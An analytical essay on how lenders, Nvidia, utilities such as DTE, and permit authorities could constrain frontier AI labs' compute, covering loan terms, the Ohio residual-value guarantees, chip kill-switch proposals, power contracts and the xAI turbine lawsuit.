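The banks that finance the Stargate buildings have a less direct connection to the chips than Valor does. At Abilene, JPMorgan Chase lent about $2.3 billion for the first two buildings and $7.1 billion for the other six, according to press reports from 2025. The borrowers are the developers' companies, which repay the loans from Oracle's rent. The bank's collateral is therefore the buildings and the lease, not Oracle's GPUs. The bank has no known contract with OpenAI.

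If the developers defaulted, JPMorgan could take over the buildings and collect Oracle's rent. A tenant as large as Oracle usually gets a non-disturbance agreement, in which the lender promises to respect the lease after a foreclosure as long as the tenant pays. With one in place, OpenAI could keep training at Abilene while the buildings changed owners. The bank would have a reason to shut the site only if Oracle stopped paying, and even then it would probably look for another tenant first.

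About 20 banks, led by Sumitomo Mitsui, BNP Paribas, Goldman Sachs and MUFG, agreed in late 2025 to lend roughly $18 billion for Project Jupiter in New Mexico, according to press reports. A delay like the one Oracle claimed in its force majeure notice would matter to the banks even without a default, because developers normally repay a construction loan with cheaper long-term debt once the building is finished and the tenant is paying full rent. At an assumed rate of 6 percent, interest on the fully drawn loan would be nearly $1.1 billion a year. Oracle has to keep covering that interest, so the banks should still receive it.

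The banks have more influence over changes to the deal, because construction lenders normally have to approve any important amendment to the main lease. If Oracle and Blue Owl agreed to delay the start of full rent, the banks could ask for a fee, more equity or a higher interest rate in return for their consent. That could make OpenAI's computers arrive later or cost more, but the banks would be bargaining over repayment and would have no reason to bring up training.

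Lenders can also sell their share of a loan to other investors. If it sells for much less than its face value, investors asked to fund the next data center can buy the old loan at a discount instead, so they will want a better return on the new one. Trouble at Jupiter could therefore make other projects more expensive to finance, even if no bank declares a default.

### Refusing the next loan

Lenders have the most power over a lab before they lend it money. A lender doesn't need a covenant, a default or a court to refuse a loan, and it loses only the interest it would have earned. The labs spend so much more than they bring in that a refusal could hurt them within months.

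SpaceX has come to depend on outside funding. In the first quarter of 2026, its operations brought in $1 billion of cash, while it spent $10.1 billion on equipment and buildings, including $7.7 billion for AI. In August its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, told investors to expect two more quarters of capital spending similar to the latest one. If that means about $18 billion a quarter, the three quarters would total $54 billion, eight times the cash its operations produced in 2025.

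In March, SpaceX used a bridge loan to replace debt that was mostly due in 2029 or 2030. The new loan is due in September 2027, or March 2028 if SpaceX uses its extensions. While the loan is outstanding, SpaceX faces having to go back to investors sooner than xAI would have, at whatever price they charge then.

There are some signs that money became harder to get in 2026, such as Oracle asking customers to pay for their own GPUs and SB Energy putting off its share sale. SpaceX's falling share price also makes raising money by selling new shares more expensive.

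Other evidence points the opposite way. SpaceX's banks more than tripled its credit line in May, and Apollo's February loan carried an interest rate of 7.375 percent, compared with the 12.5 percent xAI paid the previous summer. The comparison isn't exact, since the February loan is backed by chips and a SpaceX guarantee. According to Paul, Weiss' *Apollo Partners With NVIDIA to Establish AI Compute Infrastructure Financing Platform*, Nvidia has formed six partnerships with financial institutions, including Apollo, to raise more than $500 billion for AI infrastructure. Frontier labs are among the intended users.

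Lenders therefore seem to have become more selective, but they are still lending. They will lend cheaply to a borrower with a strong guarantor and want more protection from a borrower without one, which is why Nvidia's guarantee matters so much to OpenAI's leases in Ohio. A lab that loses one lender can look for another, or for a supplier willing to act as guarantor.

A lab would be forced to change its plans only if most lenders refused to fund it, and lenders have no easy way to organize that. A broad refusal would more likely come from a general loss of confidence in AI companies' ability to repay, which could hurt a cautious lab more than a reckless one with better revenue. If SpaceX could borrow no more money, it would have to cut back its next phase, but it could keep training on the gigawatt it already has for as long as it could pay the rent and the power bill.

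## What can a chip maker do after delivery?

Valor's vehicles can ask for their chips back because they still own them. Nvidia made and sold those chips, and it has no publicly known claim on them apart from its stake in the Valor fund. Nvidia (2026) told investors in its August quarterly report that "we do not have physical control of our products after sale". It was explaining why it relies on customers to keep chips out of countries under export controls, but the same is true of chips used by a lab in Tennessee.

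Nvidia often has no sales contract with the lab. Its direct buyers include server makers, distributors and cloud companies as well as AI developers. At Abilene, for example, Oracle bought the chips, so if OpenAI broke a condition that Nvidia cared about, Nvidia could complain only to Oracle.

An unpaid seller quickly loses the right to take its goods back. Perera reports that Nvidia's customers owed it $81 billion on October 25, 2026. Under New York's version of the Uniform Commercial Code, a seller that discovers a credit buyer is insolvent can normally demand the goods back only within ten days after the buyer receives them, or longer if the buyer lied in writing about its finances. After that, a seller without a lien has to wait for payment with the other creditors. Installing a rack and getting it to work can easily take more than ten days.

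### Software, repairs and support

GPUs need software to do anything useful. A driver lets the computer's operating system communicate with the chip, and CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, lets engineers write programs that run on it. Nvidia licenses this software rather than selling it, so in theory it could withdraw permission to use it after delivery.

The limits in Nvidia's standard terms mostly protect its business. The CUDA license has barred customers from reverse engineering the software, and from taking apart its output to make CUDA programs run on other companies' chips. Since 2017, the driver license for Nvidia's gaming cards has ruled out most data center use, which steers businesses toward more expensive chips. Nothing in these terms deals with how dangerous a customer's model might be.

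Nvidia has a fairly broad right to end the CUDA license. Traditionally it could do so if a customer broke the terms and didn't fix the problem within 30 days of notice, if the customer sued Nvidia over the software, or if Nvidia decided that offering the software was no longer commercially viable. The customer then had to stop using the software and destroy its copies. A lab or cloud provider that spends billions on chips probably negotiates better terms.

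But ending a license doesn't stop a chip, because the ordinary data center driver runs without needing approval from Nvidia. A lab could keep training with the copies it already had, and Nvidia would have to sue for a court order to stop it, which could take months. Since 2022 Nvidia has also published part of the driver as open source, under a license it can't easily revoke, though the CUDA libraries and the chips' internal software are still closed.

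Nvidia sells some software that needs continuing permission. Its vGPU product, which divides one GPU among several virtual machines, slows down if it can't get a license from a license server. A frontier lab can do without vGPU because it trains on thousands of whole GPUs. Nvidia's terms for paid business software have also typically let it audit customers, mainly to check that they have bought enough licenses, so an auditor would count machines rather than examine models.

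If Nvidia refused to repair a lab's GPUs, the harm would build slowly. Nvidia used $401 million of its warranty provision in the quarter to July 2026, about 0.4 percent of that quarter's revenue, so broken parts seem to cost little compared with new sales. If 5 percent of a lab's GPUs failed for good each year and it could get no replacements, a cluster of 100,000 would still have 95,000 after a year. The lab would also lose security fixes and the help of Nvidia's engineers with unfamiliar faults, which would matter more the longer the dispute went on. In many cases the lab would get its repairs from the company that built the servers, so Nvidia would need that company to cooperate.

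### Disabling chips from a distance

A remote off switch would let whoever controlled it stop a training run in minutes, without a court order or access to the building. Nvidia warned in its August report that the US government might make "chip tracking and throttling mechanisms" a condition of export licenses. These could disable or impair a GPU when they detected an unauthorized configuration, use or location. A location check would not affect a lab whose chips are where they should be, but a check on use could if the rules ever covered training.

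Nvidia says its chips have no such built-in weakness. It publicly rejected kill switches in August 2025, arguing that hackers and hostile governments would exploit them. It also has a commercial reason to object. After US lawmakers proposed mandatory chip features, China's government questioned whether the H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, had hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia says this discouraged customers.

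Nvidia has released a much milder tool. In December 2025 it described monitoring software that data center owners can choose to install. The software reports on the condition of their GPUs and can help establish where they are. Nvidia said it only reads information and can't change how the chips run. An owner could remove the software to stop sharing this information with Nvidia.

Proposals in Congress go further, but they are aimed at exports. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require location checks on advanced chips before they go abroad. Representative Bill Foster has argued for also preventing chips from starting up without the proper license. In August 2026 Nvidia still described tracking and throttling as things the government might require. Nvidia also named two other measures, both concerning foreign access. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate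 passed in October 2025 as part of a defense bill, dealt with who gets chips first, and Congress left it out of the final version. The Remote Access Security Act could stop cloud companies from serving firms with Chinese parent companies.

Supporters of these mechanisms want someone to be able to withdraw access to chips after delivery, an ability Egan and Heim valued in the cloud. It is hard to decide who should have that power. If Nvidia held the keys, a private company could cut off its own customers and those of its competitors. If a government held them, labs and foreign buyers would have to trust that government, and attackers would know what to steal.

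### How the Ohio guarantee works

Nvidia's most detailed rights after delivery concern buildings rather than chips. In August 2026 it agreed to guarantee the residual value of nine of the buildings that SB Energy plans to lease to OpenAI in Pike County, Ohio. Such a guarantee covers part of the shortfall if an asset turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount. In *Nvidia is not backing OpenAI’s rent. It is backing the buildings*, Dina (2026) compares it to the promise behind a car lease, which is about what the car will be worth.

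The nine guarantees have a combined cap of $105 billion and cover 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity. The average is $11.7 billion per building, more than the roughly $9 billion each might cost SB Energy, because the guarantees also include power and transmission costs. Each guarantee takes effect only when its lease starts. Nvidia expects the first lease to start in its 2029 fiscal year, which begins at the end of January 2028, so none of the guarantees covers a tenant yet.

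Nvidia published an unsigned form of the guarantee with its August report, and SB Energy filed the signed version for Building 1 in November. Under the published form, a missed rent payment would lead to a payout roughly like this:

1. SB Energy notifies the tenant and Nvidia of the default, and both cure periods run out.
2. If SB Energy then has the right to end the lease and really intends to, it sends Nvidia a second notice.
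3. Nvidia gets time to check the claim and covers certain costs while it does so. The length of this period is blacked out.
4. Nvidia chooses what happens to the lease.
5. If a new lease or a sale brings in less than the guaranteed minimum value, Nvidia pays roughly the difference.

If the tenant becomes insolvent, the process can also start at the second notice. SB Energy can't use any remedy against the tenant before it sends that notice, and it can't end the lease before Nvidia has had its time to choose. Evicting a tenant from one of these nine buildings would therefore take longer than the cure periods alone.

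Nvidia has five choices, and the detailed rules for most of them are blacked out:

| Nvidia's choice | What happens next | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Take over the lease | Nvidia, or a company it names, becomes the tenant | Loses the building |
| Find a new tenant | SB Energy has to make reasonable efforts to relet it | Loses the building if SB Energy finds one |
| Sell | SB Energy puts the building on the market | Depends on the blacked-out terms |
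| Let the lease end | SB Energy may terminate it | Loses the building |
| Wait | Nvidia pays specified costs for up to a year, and can switch to another choice at any time | The lease continues for now |

Dina says SB Energy must first try to relet the site and then try to sell it before Nvidia pays. The published form instead lets Nvidia choose the route. In both accounts, Nvidia's main payment comes last. SB Energy must also pursue the tenant's insurance and its parent company, and whatever it collects from them reduces Nvidia's liability.

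Suppose a building has a guaranteed minimum value of $10 billion when OpenAI's tenant company fails, and SB Energy can recover only $7 billion from a new lease. Nvidia would pay about $3 billion. OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays SB Energy, according to Constellation Research's report on Nvidia's August 17 filing, but a tenant that couldn't pay its rent probably couldn't repay Nvidia either.

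SB Energy can sell a building with its lease and keep the right to any payments under Nvidia's guarantee, provided the buyer signs a waiver. Perera found this clause in the signed guarantee for Building 1. A buyer on those terms would bear the loss if the tenant failed.

### What Nvidia gets for it

In exchange for the guarantees, OpenAI and SB Energy will use only Nvidia's computing equipment in the nine buildings for at least 20 years, with limited exceptions. Nvidia estimates that each generation of its systems there could include about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue. At the 74.8 percent gross margin it reported for the quarter to October, that would leave roughly $112 billion to $150 billion before research and other overheads, more than the cap on all nine guarantees. OpenAI would be expected to replace the chips several times over the life of the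 leases.

Nvidia also has an option to back about 3.8 more gigawatts, nearly all the rest of the campus. It paid $1.5 billion in advance for shares in SB Energy, at 10 percent below the price in a public offering. It promised to buy about $1.5 billion more at full price if SB Energy itself raises at least that much.

OpenAI may be able to end the guarantees early by earning a good enough credit rating or providing a bank's guarantee instead. It is less clear whether doing so would end Nvidia's exclusive position, because the 20-year promise runs from the start of each lease and the sentence after it is blacked out.

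If the two companies fell out and Nvidia refused to sell OpenAI chips, the exclusive arrangement could leave OpenAI paying rent on halls that it couldn't fill with anyone else's hardware. The public parts of the guarantee contain no promise by Nvidia to sell OpenAI any chips. A careful tenant would insist on an exception for a refusal to supply. That exception may be among those Nvidia blacked out, or in a separate supply contract.

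Nvidia could also end up owning machines inside the buildings. In July 2026 the Journal reported that Nvidia was considering financing $350 billion of chip purchases for OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia could reportedly backstop $250B loan for new OpenAI data center campus* (2026). HotHardware's *NVIDIA Backs OpenAI’s Gigantic 8GW Ohio AI Mega-Campus In Restructured Deal* described those talks as still going on after the guarantee was signed. The guarantee already lets Nvidia's staff enter, with notice and during business hours, to inspect, repossess and remove Nvidia's own equipment, subject to the tenant's rights under the lease. SB Energy gives up any claim to that equipment. If Nvidia leased chips to OpenAI, it would have a lessor's rights and an agreed way into the building. It has no such access to equipment that OpenAI owns.

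### Rescuing a tenant or disciplining it

Nvidia's right to cure a default does not let it evict OpenAI from a building while OpenAI is paying. Only unpaid money or insolvency triggers the steps that follow, so a dangerous training run would not trigger them, even if it broke the lease in some other way.

Even without a default, OpenAI and SB Energy need Nvidia's written consent to change the lease or the related power contracts. If they made a change without it, Nvidia wouldn't be liable for the consequences. Nvidia could therefore object if they agreed to add a safety condition to the lease, or ask for something in return for consenting. But it can use this right only when they want a change.

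Nvidia would have much more influence once OpenAI was in financial trouble, because Nvidia has no duty to pay a bill that OpenAI misses. It could offer to cover the rent only if OpenAI met certain conditions, and OpenAI would probably accept demanding terms to avoid losing nine buildings. Those conditions could in principle include safety measures, but Nvidia would more likely ask for shares, a larger chip order or earlier repayment.

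Nvidia would also have good reason not to let OpenAI fail. At the average rent for the campus, paying for all nine buildings for a year would cost Nvidia about $10 billion, while its guarantees are capped at $105 billion. The Next Web's *Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2bn for the second quarter* estimates that Nvidia has invested roughly $50 billion in frontier AI labs, and $7.77 billion of its profit that quarter came from gains on shares it holds. A public dispute with OpenAI could reduce the value of those investments and make other customers' lenders nervous.

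The threat to withhold rescue works best if OpenAI has no other source of help. SoftBank might step in, since it owns much of the landlord and a large part of OpenAI. Nvidia expects it could find other users for the site, so it may not need OpenAI there forever. Each side's bargaining power would depend on how many other companies wanted the buildings at the time.

### Refusing the next generation

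Nvidia has more power over chips it hasn't sold yet. Unless it has already promised them to a buyer, it can refuse an order without waiting for a default.

Refusing would also cost Nvidia little at the moment. In August 2026 Nvidia (2026) told investors that customers' forecasts pointed to its growth doubling the next year, but that it expected growth of about 70 percent because it couldn't get enough supply. A chip withheld from one lab would soon go to another buyer. Over several years, refusing would cost more. Nvidia values its existing and planned business with OpenAI through 2030, including the optional part of the Ohio campus, at around $600 billion, which is more than a year of its total revenue at the latest quarterly rate.

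A lab cut off from new chips would fall further behind its competitors with each generation. Nvidia's newest platform, Vera Rubin, brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A rack of the next version, Rubin Ultra, is due in the second half of 2027 and should be more than four times as fast as the systems Nvidia was selling in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's figures. Another generation, Feynman, is planned for 2028. Futurum's *NVIDIA’s Credit Support Buys Exclusivity at OpenAI’s Ohio Data Center* points out that GPUs lose value on a schedule that only Nvidia controls.

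To keep new chips from a lab, Nvidia would also have to stop other companies from supplying it. If Nvidia refused to sell to OpenAI but kept selling to Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon, OpenAI could rent the new chips from those companies. Nvidia could sell them fewer chips or forbid them to serve OpenAI, but that would antagonize its largest customers and invite antitrust complaints.

The closest test of refusing sales is China, although the US government imposed the restrictions there. In April 2025 it began requiring a license to export Nvidia's H20 chip, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. The US later allowed some sales, but China restricted them. Nvidia says its exclusion from the market helped rivals there gain more developers and customers. Chinese developers kept producing models, and Nvidia now lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi among the leading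 open ones. The Chinese government pushed companies toward local chips, so an American lab might find switching harder. Still, the episode suggests that refusing sales slows developers down and gives them a lasting reason to buy elsewhere.

Nvidia could also decline to guarantee more buildings. It has sole discretion over its option on the rest of the Ohio campus. Colette Kress, who became interim chief executive in November 2026 after Jensen Huang left, said of financial risk that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating future investments, commitments and guarantees". By then its guarantees totaled $118 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Signals AI Financing Flywheel Will Continue, But ‘Disciplined’*. Now that Nvidia is choosier about whom it backs, it could attach safety conditions to its support, but it has shown no public sign of wanting to.

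### Who else could supply the chips?

OpenAI has made large deals with three other chip suppliers. In October 2025 it agreed to use 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and AMD gave it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares as it met certain milestones. The same month OpenAI announced 10 gigawatts of its own chips, which it is developing with Broadcom. In January 2026 it agreed to take 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, which makes very large chips suited to answering users quickly.

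Together these come to 16.75 gigawatts, more than the roughly 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment that OpenAI has or plans to have, not counting the optional part of Ohio. But these plans run for years, and the first AMD and Broadcom deployments were due only in the second half of 2026. Cerebras's machines are more for serving users than for training. OpenAI's best model, GPT-6 Astra, was reportedly trained on Nvidia GPUs, so a refusal today would still affect its main training work. If the AMD and Broadcom chips arrive on time and work well at scale, the same refusal in 2029 would be much less serious, except in the nine Ohio buildings.

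Anthropic is already less exposed to losing Nvidia's chips, because it also uses Trainium chips and TPUs. It was already using Nvidia GPUs through cloud providers in November 2025, so Nvidia overstated the change when it announced that month that Anthropic would run on its equipment "for the first time", starting with one gigawatt. Losing access to new Nvidia GPUs would slow Anthropic's growth, but it would still have two other kinds of chip it knows how to use.

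However, those chips come from Google and Amazon, which also run the machines. Using these chips makes Anthropic less dependent on a company that can mostly only refuse future orders, and more dependent on two that can lock it out immediately.

xAI has the least protection from Nvidia. Colossus runs on Nvidia GPUs, and SpaceX has no deal on the scale of OpenAI's with another supplier. Nvidia couldn't easily stop the machines already there, but a refusal would threaten the next phase of Colossus II.

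A lab may also find it hard to switch suppliers, even with several chip companies to choose from. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Broadcom all depend heavily on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, and their AI chips need the same kinds of advanced memory. Nvidia's commitments to buy future supply and capacity rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, mainly because of multi-year memory contracts. If Nvidia turned a lab away, the lab would have to seek more chips from rivals that compete with Nvidia for manufacturing capacity and memory.

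## What can power companies and permit authorities do?

Nvidia can withhold future chips from a lab, but an electricity company can shut down the chips the lab already has just by opening a switch at a substation. A contract and a regulator limit when the company may do that. Much of the contract is public for the Stargate site in Saline Township, Michigan, where an Oracle subsidiary buys the power.

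### The power contract in Michigan

The local utility, DTE Electric, signed the contract with the Oracle subsidiary, Green Chile Ventures, in October 2025. Under DTE Electric's *Primary Supply Agreement* (2025), it will supply up to 1,383 megawatts until February 2045, and Green Chile can ask for two ten-year extensions. Oracle guarantees the payments. OpenAI will use the computers, but it isn't a party to the contract and its name doesn't appear in the published text.

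Green Chile has to pay for at least 80 percent of the capacity it has reserved, even if it uses less, though the minimum drops if DTE can't deliver that much. It also commits for at least 19 years. DTE's other large customers pay for at least 50 to 60 percent and commit for five years, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025).

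DTE can act against Green Chile on several grounds:

| What goes wrong | Time Green Chile has to fix it |
|---|---|
| It misses a payment | 20 days after DTE's notice |
| It fails to keep up the required financial guarantees | 10 business days after notice |
| It breaks another important term | 30 days after notice, or 60 if it can't manage it in 30 |
| It goes bankrupt | None |
| It breaks DTE's operating procedures | None in the published text |

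Once a cure period runs out, DTE may suspend service, or end the contract on five business days' notice. If Green Chile stopped paying, it could lose its power about three weeks after DTE's first notice, when a landlord would probably still be preparing an eviction case. Federal law normally stops a utility from cutting off a customer just for filing for bankruptcy, as long as the customer gives some assurance that it will pay future bills, even though bankruptcy looks like the fastest trigger in the table.

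DTE must send copies of its default notices to Oracle and to the landlord, which Related Digital owns. It doesn't have to tell OpenAI. The contract gives no rights to outsiders, so OpenAI couldn't insist on paying the bill itself. It would have to rely on Oracle, as it does at Abilene.

DTE would risk little in court if it cut the power by mistake. Under the contract, it owes no damages for most interruptions, although it left the exceptions out of the public copy, and neither side can claim lost profits. Green Chile could also complain to the Michigan Public Service Commission, which regulates DTE's prices and terms of service. A complaint would probably deter DTE more than a lawsuit, because DTE needs the commission's goodwill whenever it asks to raise rates.

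### Does the contract cover what the computers do?

No published clause restricts what Green Chile or its customers compute. Green Chile must use the power at the site and can't resell it. Neither company may come under the control of a person or country under US sanctions. The other terms cover money and electricity.

The operating procedures are a possible exception, because DTE did not publish them. DTE may suspend service temporarily "at all times" if Green Chile fails to follow them. They probably cover the site's electrical behavior, since the next clause protects DTE from claims over damage from sudden swings in the site's power use. Large training runs cause such swings and could break the procedures, but engineers could smooth out the swings without changing what the model learns.

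The clause on changes in the law could matter more. Either company could end the contract by sending a notice if a change in the law, which can be an executive order, made it illegal for either one to carry out the contract. If a government banned utilities from supplying power to an unlicensed training run, for example, DTE could stop immediately without breaking its contract. The government would first need the legal authority to issue such a ban, which is the same gap Heim and colleagues found when they studied cloud providers.

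### What it costs to leave

Green Chile usually owes an exit payment if the contract ends early, unless it ends because DTE defaulted. The payment is based on the demand charge, a monthly fee for each kilowatt of capacity that the utility must keep available.

Suppose a data center has reserved 1,000 megawatts at a demand charge of $20 per kilowatt per month. It closes with 60 months left in the period that the exit payment covers. The payment would be:

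1. 80 percent of 1,000 megawatts is 800 megawatts, or 800,000 kilowatts.
2. 800,000 kilowatts at $20 each is $16 million a month.
3. $16 million a month for 60 months is $960 million.

In Saline, the covered period lasts until ten years after the site reaches its full reserved capacity. DTE's sample calculation assumes the site gets there in December 2027 and uses a minimum charge of about $19 million a month. An exit in December 2027 would cost $2.26 billion, and that amount would fall by $19 million each month afterward. If DTE ended the contract because of Green Chile's default after the first eight years, it could claim only 24 months of charges, or about $457 million.

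The exit payment is large for a power bill but small compared with the cost of the computers. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, equipment for a 1,383-megawatt site would cost nearly $39 billion. The payment alone wouldn't keep Oracle in Michigan if the company had a good reason to leave.

It also makes cutting off a customer cheaper for DTE, which could claim the money from Oracle. But if Oracle couldn't pay either, DTE would bear the loss, because the commission's December 2025 approval of the contract required DTE to cover any costs of serving the site that it couldn't recover from Green Chile. DTE would therefore want to act while Oracle could still pay.

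### Who loses power first in a shortage

When a grid runs short of electricity, its operators cut off some customers to prevent a wider blackout. The Michigan commission approved the Saline contract only on condition that DTE would reduce or interrupt the data center's supply before anyone else's. The contract also requires Green Chile to try to stay within its reserved capacity when the regional grid operator, MISO, warns of a shortage.

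According to the commission, Michigan hasn't had to cut off customers for lack of generating capacity since MISO's market began. Green Chile will pay for 1,383 megawatts of battery storage, which should make a shortage less likely. DTE will own and run the batteries for the benefit of its grid, so Green Chile can't count on them as its own backup supply.

Texas passed a similar rule in 2025. Senate Bill 6 requires large new customers to accept that the grid operator, ERCOT, may cut off their power in an emergency (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). They must also pay for most of the grid upgrades they need and show that they control their site. The cut-off rules mainly apply to customers that connect after 2025, so they probably don't cover the first Abilene buildings.

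Some Texas data centers share a site with a power plant. In July 2026 the Public Utility Commission of Texas ruled that the plant's capacity doesn't limit how much of their supply ERCOT can cut, according to the law firm White & Case. If a data center uses 500 megawatts next to a 300-megawatt plant, ERCOT could tell it to give up more than 300 megawatts in an emergency.

Memphis Light, Gas and Water, a city-owned utility, delivers grid power to the first Colossus building. It buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company. In November 2024 TVA's board approved 150 megawatts for xAI, which agreed to use less when the grid was under strain. That was half of the 0.3 gigawatts SpaceX reports for its computers that year. Cutting the grid supply would have hurt xAI, but it also had batteries and gas turbines.

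Emergency cuts give power companies little leverage over a lab. The cuts happen when electricity is short, regardless of the customer's conduct, and power usually returns within hours. A lab that saves checkpoints regularly would lose those hours and a little work. A utility that cut off a customer without a shortage or a default would break its own rules.

### How xAI avoided the wait for the grid

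Connecting a large data center to the grid can take years. xAI got its first cluster running in 122 days partly because it brought in gas turbines. A site that generates its own power no longer depends on a utility that can switch it off. But burning gas pollutes the air, so the operator needs permits, and anyone entitled to enforce the pollution laws gains some control over the site.

xAI ran as many as 35 turbines at the first Colossus building, and the NAACP, a civil rights organization, said they had no permits. xAI later removed 20 and obtained permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The county health department issued the permits in July 2025, five months after xAI released Grok 3, which it had trained at Colossus. The dispute changed how xAI powered the site but came too late to affect that model.

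xAI put the turbines for Colossus II across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Its subsidiary installed them between August and December 2025, according to the NAACP's complaint. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality said in 2025 that they didn't need air permits because they were "temporary" and "mobile". Each one stands on a trailer and may run for up to 12 months. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reported that the federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view of such turbines in January 2026.

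In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, with a total capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, to replace the temporary ones, according to TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti*. SpaceX says it will remove the temporary turbines by July 2027.

### The Southaven lawsuit

The NAACP sued in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private groups take polluters to court when regulators don't act. It wants federal judge Debra Brown to stop the company from running the turbines until it completes the permit process.

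In June the US Department of Justice sided with the company and asked Brown to dismiss the case. It argued that the data center was vital to national security because the military uses versions of Grok, including to choose targets. On October 19 Brown let the government take part but refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that Congress meant citizens to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

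On October 30 Brown also rejected the company's request for dismissal and found that the turbines were not mobile sources under Mississippi's air rules (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*). That undercut the company's main defense, but she has not yet decided whether it broke the law or whether to order the turbines off while the case continues. As of November 30, the government was seeking permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*).

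If Brown ordered the turbines off, Colossus II could lose most of its power. The NAACP's complaint lists at least 27 turbines totaling 495 megawatts, or about 18 megawatts each. The company has since increased the number to 69. If the others are about the same size, all 69 together can produce roughly 1.3 gigawatts, more than the 1 gigawatt that SpaceX's computers were drawing across both Colossus sites in March 2026.

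Brown could also give SpaceX time to finish the permanent plant. Judges weigh the public interest before issuing an order of this kind, so the government could raise national security again then. She called those concerns irrelevant to the government's request for dismissal, but she might treat them differently when deciding whether to shut down power that the Pentagon says it relies on.

Most of the outsiders with rights over a data center lose money if it closes, but the NAACP has no stake in SpaceX and no loan or rent to protect. It is suing on behalf of people who live near the plant, who would breathe cleaner air if it shut down. The NAACP therefore has good reason to carry out its threat to shut the plant down, but it needs a judge to order it. More than seven months after it sued, the turbines were still running.

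Fines could also matter if the NAACP wins. It is asking for up to about €107,000 a day for each violation, according to TecnoAndroid. If a court counted each of the 69 turbines as a separate violation every day for a year, the maximum would be about €2.7 billion. Anthropic pays SpaceX that much rent in two or three months, and judges rarely impose the maximum.

### A regulator that would rather not act

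Mississippi's regulator has shown little interest in shutting the turbines down. After the October 30 ruling, it said the order didn't bind it because it wasn't a party to the case, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges*. It has also let the company run some of the turbines for five months beyond the usual 12 because the permanent ones are late.

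It has been firmer about water. In July 2026 its inspectors confirmed that SpaceX's subsidiary had begun building on about 30 acres without the permits that protect streams from construction runoff. The maximum fine is $25,000 per day of work without a permit. SpaceX told investors that it might have to pay up to $6.1 million, which is about 0.03 percent of the $20 billion it plans to spend on the site. A company in a hurry could easily accept a fine that small in order to build faster.

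### The pipeline and the permit in New Mexico

Project Jupiter, the Stargate site in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is harder to power without permission because its fuel cells need a gas pipeline that has not been built. State officials have refused to let the pipeline cross state land, and the state has not yet decided on the power plant's air permit.

In February 2026 the pipeline company Energy Transfer asked to lease 0.63 miles of New Mexico state land for a pipeline route of about 17 miles. The state land commissioner, Stephanie Garcia Richard, refused in March, saying the project wasn't in the interest of the trust that owns the land, according to Source NM's *NM state land commissioner rejects application for gas pipeline* (2026). KSFR's *New Mexico land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter-related pipeline* (2026) reported that she refused again in July because she thought the pipeline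 would benefit the project's investors but bring nothing to state lands.

Garcia Richard was acting as a landowner, so she didn't have to show that the pipeline would break any rule or give the company time to fix anything. But a landowner can block only the use of its own land, and her office told the company to find another route. Federal energy regulators have the final say on where the pipeline goes.

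The air permit for a 2.46-gigawatt fuel cell plant has been slower. The New Mexico Environment Department had planned a public hearing for September 14, but the state's Supreme Court paused the process in August after an environmental group, New Energy Economy, argued that the hearing was premature without an approved pipeline. The court denied the group's request in mid-September and let the process resume, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). The hearing officer had stepped aside after other groups accused him of bias, so the department needed to find a new one.

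While the permit was pending, Oracle changed the design of the power plant. In October it announced it would cut the plant's yearly greenhouse gas emissions from about 8.8 million tons to 5.7 million. An Oracle executive credited the department's "hard technical questions", according to Source NM's *Oracle says it will cut Project Jupiter emissions* (2026). The day before the announcement, New Energy Economy had asked the hearing officer to throw out the application, citing emails about recent modeling that suggested the plant could produce much higher concentrations of pollutants.

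Oracle's change shows how much a company will concede to get a permit it can't build without. The department never had to refuse anything. But the new design needed another technical review, and in November the department and the developer jointly asked to cancel the hearing, then scheduled for December 7. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reported that the site already has finished buildings with no power. Oracle had already blamed power delays in its September force majeure notice.

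The next governor may be less welcoming. Deb Haaland, who won the November election, plans to pause large data center projects on her first day in office while legislators write new rules. She will also choose who runs the department that decides on the permit.

### The pause in Texas

In August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centers from connecting to the grid until ERCOT had audited them. Developers had asked to connect 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the Texas grid's record demand, and regulators expect much of it will never be built.

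Developers could have avoided a freeze on grid connections by generating their own power. Abbott blocked this in September by telling the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers as well, including the air permits that gas plants need. He also demanded information about each project, including who owned it, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers*. The state could learn more about who owns each layer from such an audit than from any company's filings.

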